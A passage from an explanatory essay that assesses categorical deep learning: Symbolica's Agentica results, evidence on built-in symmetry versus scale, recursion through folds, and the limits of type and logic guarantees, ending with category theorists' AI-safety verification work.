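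*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes coding agents, built on an open-weight language model, that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 using four modest graphics processors. The agents write programs, test them and keep notes in files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, and does not list category theory among them.

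### Category theory's part in the scores

Opus and GPT are large transformers, the kind of model that Morgan set out to replace. Agentica does not change their architecture or weights, so its scores cannot show that categorical deep learning produces better networks. If anything, they show how well a transformer can perform when it can run code.

The closest link between Agentica and category theory is type checking, and the link is weak. Type checking lets two functions compose only if the output type of the first matches the input type of the second, just as two arrows in a category compose only if the first ends where the second begins. But any typed programming language does this, and a programmer can build a harness like Agentica without knowing any category theory. Symbolica's benchmark posts don't compare the same agent with and without type checking, which would test whether the types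 matter.

Agentica delivers a modest version of the promise that people could check a model's reasoning, because it answers a puzzle with a short program that anyone can read and run. But the model that wrote the program remains as opaque as before.

### The unreleased architecture

Symbolica has not publicly given up its original ambition. In 2026, *Neural + Symbolic* still described a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" as the basis for a general program synthesis engine. The company chose program synthesis and theorem proving because it considers them the narrow domain most likely to yield general reasoning. The design runs arbitrary recursive programs inside the model, and a single representation is supposed to let the system propose a plan, test it and confirm that it is correct. The programs it generates would be "provably correct". Agentica does not offer that guarantee,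 since a Python function that fits every example can still fail on the next grid.

On the same page, Symbolica acknowledges that "We have not yet solved general purpose program synthesis, and success is not guaranteed." It presents Agentica as the "first steps". Agentica is a harness that contains none of the architecture, so this description is generous, but both systems do search for programs and test them by running them.

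Symbolica does not appear to have published a model built on this architecture or any test of one. By April 2026 the company's blog listed five posts, all about Agentica, and none covered the coding assistant that Morgan had promised for early 2025. In *Introducing Agentica* (2026), Symbolica launched a product that lets people without programming skills set up agents that watch for flats to rent in San Francisco or designer sales in London. The product runs on "off-the-shelf models", but on its home page, *Building Reasoning Machines*, Symbolica faults ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for sharing one core architecture that makes them expensive to train, difficult to validate and prone to hallucination.

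## Doubts about the payoff, and the evidence

Symbolica has published no test of a categorical architecture, so evidence on whether the theory is useful in practice has to come from elsewhere. Some of the earliest doubts came from category theorists. In *Discussion*, Kimmey (2024) asked an online forum for category theorists about the position paper, and one member mentioned a concern there that AI hype might affect their field. John Baez, who thought category theory should be very helpful, replied that the paper was "not a recipe for machine learning: it's a sketch of a plan". He expected Symbolica to need at least a year or two to reach commercial results. Baez had spent about 14 years applying category theory to modelling, and his own project progressed quickly only after he began working with epidemiologists and computer scientists.

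In June 2025, a reader of Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024) asked which concrete machine-learning problems category theory was solving. Baez replied that he thought it was better at solving abstract problems.

A more general objection is the "bitter lesson", which the AI researcher Richard Sutton set out in 2019. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, but in the long run general methods with more data and computing power outperform those systems. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* applies the lesson to mathematics, which used to guide machine learning but now can't easily explain the field's latest results. Categorical networks still learn their weights from data, so the lesson doesn't automatically apply to them, but it does if the built-in structure is wrong for the task or makes the network harder to train at scale.

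### New designs or new descriptions

The theory may also merely redescribe networks that others invented without it. Nye (2025), a supporter, makes a similar complaint. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* extends categorical deep learning to logic but calls the original framework "fundamentally descriptive rather than prescriptive". Nye argues that the framework characterises the architectures that satisfy a constraint but gives no procedure for building ones that reason logically.

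This is a little unfair, since the theory does give a procedure for folds. Suppose every expression in a small programming language is a number, a sum of two expressions, or an if-then-else made from three. The matching endofunctor is N + X² + X³, and the network needs one cell for each of the three cases. CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* describes this step from a language's grammar to an architecture as "virtually mechanical". But a good functional programmer could write the same network without knowing what an endofunctor is. Making the step systematic is useful, but it isn't evidence that the resulting network beats a transformer.

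In the comments under Baez's post, Gavranović defended the descriptive work itself. He wrote that researchers almost always try to teach networks algorithms without first defining those algorithms rigorously. He and Lessard also reported "fantastic progress" at Symbolica but gave no results.

A better candidate for a new design comes from work by Dudzik and others on asynchronous networks. In a typical graph neural network, every node sends messages at every step. This is wasteful when the network imitates the Bellman-Ford algorithm, because most distance estimates don't change at most steps. If nodes are to send messages only when there is something new to send, the order in which messages arrive must not affect the result. The 1-cocycle condition ensures this by requiring that what a node sends after receiving two messages together equals the combination of what it sends after each in turn.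 Gavranović and colleagues note that their lax algebras can express this condition.

For example, suppose a place with an estimate of 12 receives the values 9 and then 7. If it handles them one at a time, it sends 9 and then 7, and a neighbour that keeps the minimum ends up with 7. If it handles both at once, it sends only 7, and the neighbour still ends up with 7. A neighbour that averaged its messages would get 8 in the first case and 7 in the second, so that design fails the test. This is a real design rule, but mathematicians used cocycles long before categorical deep learning, and stating the rule requires only a monoid acting on a set of states.

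Abbott and Zardini claim that a formal account of architectures "requires the use of category theory", because engineers have to analyse a network as mathematics, as an algorithm and as low-level code. They have also used diagrams to derive fast attention algorithms, which compute ordinary attention while moving less data through a processor's memory. Faster code is arguably the most promising practical benefit so far, but the network still computes the same function. By 2022, engineers had already developed FlashAttention, the best-known algorithm of this kind, without this formalism.

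Other work has taken the theory further from practice. *From categorized neural architectures to subexponential proof theory* (2026) starts with a family of architectures and derives a logic that tracks how each input may be used. Its examples include a two-block network, but the results are theorems about the logic.

In *NeSyCat Theory*, Schellhorn calls the divide between AI researchers and category theorists "deep" and warns that more theorems of this sort would widen it. Schellhorn instead offers working Haskell code that handles parameters through Para. A programmer writes a logical formula once and can use it both to train a network and to evaluate it probabilistically. The running example classifies whether a point in a square lies inside a circle, a task that a small conventional network can easily learn. The code shows that the categorical description runs on a computer, but the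 example is too easy to show any advantage in performance.

### Built-in symmetry at scale

Researchers have tested the bitter lesson much more thoroughly on symmetry. In 2024 Google DeepMind moved away from equivariant layers in AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The developers relied on data augmentation, training an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples.

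*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled comparison of two transformers trained to predict the motion of colliding objects, using 400,000 simulated scenes. The equivariant transformer had the symmetries of rotation, reflection and shifts in space built in, and the other was an ordinary transformer. Across training runs of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant transformer's error was about half that of the ordinary one. By the paper's fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error.

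That advantage may be smaller in practice. The budgets count idealised operations, but two models with the same count could differ in real training time by as much as a factor of ten, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. When Brehmer and colleagues limited the data and trained for thousands of passes, augmentation made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one. Their largest budget was about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

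In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of building symmetry into a network grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The error fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is the training compute and a larger γ means faster improvement.

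| Network | Geometric information it uses | γ | Error remaining after a tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | relative positions, with no symmetry built in | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | higher-order equivariant features | 0.403 | 40% |

If this pattern holds generally, it is a serious problem for the bitter lesson, because more compute would widen the gap instead of closing it. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry didn't improve the unconstrained network's γ, although Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried only one such penalty. But the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC's messages, for instance, depend on four atoms at a time. Increasing the order of the features within eSEN also raised γ, but all those versions were equivariant,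 so that comparison measures the effect of richer features.

The biggest gap in the study is the transformer, which Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out because it became unstable as they scaled it up. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) reports that a plain transformer with no built-in geometry, trained on the same collection of molecules, was competitive with eSEN in accuracy and ran faster despite having many more parameters. It also learned to respect rotations almost perfectly, with an average similarity score above 0.99. The unconstrained network in the table therefore seems to understate what an ordinary architecture can do. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) takes a middle course by having a transformer learn the symmetry through an extra training objective on its internal representation.

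Smaller experiments help explain when building in the symmetry is worthwhile. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compares a network with built-in symmetry to the same network trained with augmentation. The equivariant version improved faster as the amount of data grew, but augmentation sometimes won when data was scarce, which is the reverse of the usual expectation. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) studies networks that approximate the effects of eddies too small for a turbulence simulation to resolve. Equivariance helped most with small networks and little data, provided the network's input included neighbouring points. These networks have to run at every point of the simulation's grid, so they can't simply be made large enough for the advantage to disappear.

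Some of the benefit may also come from averaging. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), an ordinary network trained with augmentation fell short of an accuracy that the equivariant network reached. When the researchers averaged the ordinary network's predictions over the transformed copies of each test input, the ordinary network matched the equivariant one exactly at every training set size. The equivariant network already did something similar in its final pooling layer.

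*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation over all rotations closed the gap in task performance but never made the symmetry exact. If the training data covers only some orientations, an ordinary network's design doesn't determine how it will behave in the others. The case for built-in symmetry is therefore good when models must be small, data covers only part of the range, or approximate symmetry isn't enough. It remains unsettled for large models trained on plenty of varied data.

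### From symmetry to recursion

Gavranović had already partly conceded the point about symmetry. In his reply under Baez's post, he wrote that transformers can learn group symmetries but fail at structured recursion, the kind of computation that folds describe. The papers he cited on recursion date from 2023 and early 2024, so they concern models much less capable than today's. His distinction still matters because most of what categorical deep learning adds to geometric deep learning concerns recursion.

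There is good reason to think that results on symmetry understate the value of these wider constraints. Someone who knows the forces on a molecule also knows the forces on a rotated copy, so augmentation produces new training examples with correct answers without further labelling. This doesn't work for a fold, because its equation relates the answer for a longer list to the answer for a shorter one through the rule r₁, which is what the network has to learn.

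Machine Learning Street Talk's *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025), a podcast episode with Gavranović, Lessard, Dudzik and Veličković, uses the addition of large numbers as an example. To add 58 and 67 by the schoolbook method, one adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 5, 6 and the carried 1 to get 12, for a total of 125. This procedure fits the theory well because it is a Mealy machine whose state is the carry. A network of that form needs to learn only a 200-entry table (ten digits by ten digits by two carries) to add numbers of any length.

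But a language model that can run Python gets the same sum right by calling the interpreter. Built-in recursion helps only when nobody can write the program in advance or when calling outside code is impractical.

Sharing one rule across every step also repeats any mistake in it. Suppose a network should learn to sum a list with the rule s′ = h + s, but it learns s′ = h + 0.99s. For a list of ten ones it returns about 9.56, which may look acceptable in training. For a hundred ones it returns about 63.4. In both cases the network satisfies the fold equations exactly, even though it has learned the wrong rule.

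Building in recursion can also slow training more than building in symmetry. In general, a fold over a thousand items takes a thousand steps in sequence, while a transformer in training processes all the positions at once. Brehmer and colleagues' factor of two therefore can't serve as an estimate for folds, where the figure could be higher or lower. Researchers would need a similar experiment comparing a model with built-in recursion to a strong transformer.

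### Type guarantees and sorting

Besides better scores, Gavranović and colleagues hope for "verifiable AI", which would let designers specify the kinds of arguments a network can use to reach its conclusions. Their most concrete suggestion is a network restricted to well-typed functions.

Suppose someone wants a network to produce a sorting function, and restricts it to functions that take a list of numbers and return a list of numbers. Functions that reverse the list or return it unchanged also have this type, written List → List. Requiring the function to be a fold doesn't single out sorting either. Insertion sort is a fold that puts each new item in its proper place among the items already sorted. Working from the right on [3, 1, 2], it produces [2], then [1, 2], then [1, 2, 3]. A fold that puts each new item at the front instead produces [2], then [1, 2], then [3, 1, 2], which is the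 original list. Both functions have the right type and satisfy the fold equations exactly.

A stricter type could require the output to be in ascending order. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies that, so the type must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Some programming languages can express such a type. For numbers, however, only one function satisfies it, so the network has nothing left to learn about which output to give, and an ordinary sorting program would do the job. Guarantees are more useful when they cover one important property and leave the rest to training, although the network can still get the rest wrong.

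The specification may also be wrong. If the user wanted the newest files first and the designer specified alphabetical order, a system guaranteed to follow the specification will return the wrong list every time. Similarly, Gavranović and colleagues observe that a network can be made invariant to a protected characteristic, but if the designer enforces this only for a field marked "sex", the network can still infer much the same information from a first name.

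A correct output also doesn't explain how the network produced it. A network that sorts every list correctly might insert items one by one, merge shorter lists, or do something that no one recognises. The fold structure helps a little, because it shows where the network stores its summary of the items read so far. But if that summary is a vector of a thousand learned numbers, the architecture doesn't show what any of them means.

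### Networks that obey logic

Nye makes the most ambitious claim about guarantees, that a categorical construction can make logical violations "mathematically impossible". Nye represents a logic's operations and laws as a Lawvere theory, a category that plays the role of a blueprint for an algebraic system, and turns this into a network in Para. For "x and y", with 0 for false and 1 for true, the network computes

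σ(β(x + y − 1.5)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The number β controls how sharply the output switches between false and true. With β = 10, "true and true" gives σ(5), or about 0.993. Nye proves that for inputs of exactly 0 or 1 the error shrinks exponentially as β grows, so the perfect guarantee holds only in the limit, and at a finite β the laws of logic hold approximately. For example, one of De Morgan's laws equates "not (x and y)" with "(not x) or (not y)". When x and y are both true and β = 10, Nye's formulas give about 0.00005 for the first expression and 0.0067 for the second. Both round to false, so the discrepancy is harmless here.

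Uncertain inputs cause more trouble. In ordinary logic, "x and x" is the same as x. But if another network supplies x = 0.6, the formula with β = 10 gives σ(−3), or about 0.05, which turns a weak "true" into a confident "false". Increasing β pushes the result even closer to 0. The proof doesn't cover such inputs, but a network that interprets images or text will produce them constantly.

The laws also impose equations that the weights must satisfy throughout training. Nye proposes an optimisation method that keeps the weights within these constraints, but leaves the specialised techniques needed in practice to future research. Even exact logic would lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. The paper is therefore a serious proposal for building some logical properties into a network, but its headline claim is too strong.

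The CyberCat Institute proposed an architecture with a still broader guarantee, that it would provably act on its designer's preferences no matter what it learned. The institute had no funding for the project, and it identified the main weakness itself. The system would be only as safe as its internal model of the world is accurate, so a robot that can never choose to hit a person might still hit one it has mistaken for a shadow.

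Some category theorists now work on AI safety with tools outside the neural network. In *Category Theorists in AI*, Baez described a £59 million programme at the UK research agency ARIA, run by David Dalrymple. It aims to build a "gatekeeper" that combines scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme supports the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, where Neil Ghani, a former Symbolica recruit, works. Another project in the programme, led by David Jaz Myers, models the environment in which an AI system will operate, so that people can inspect the assumptions that a safety proof depends on.
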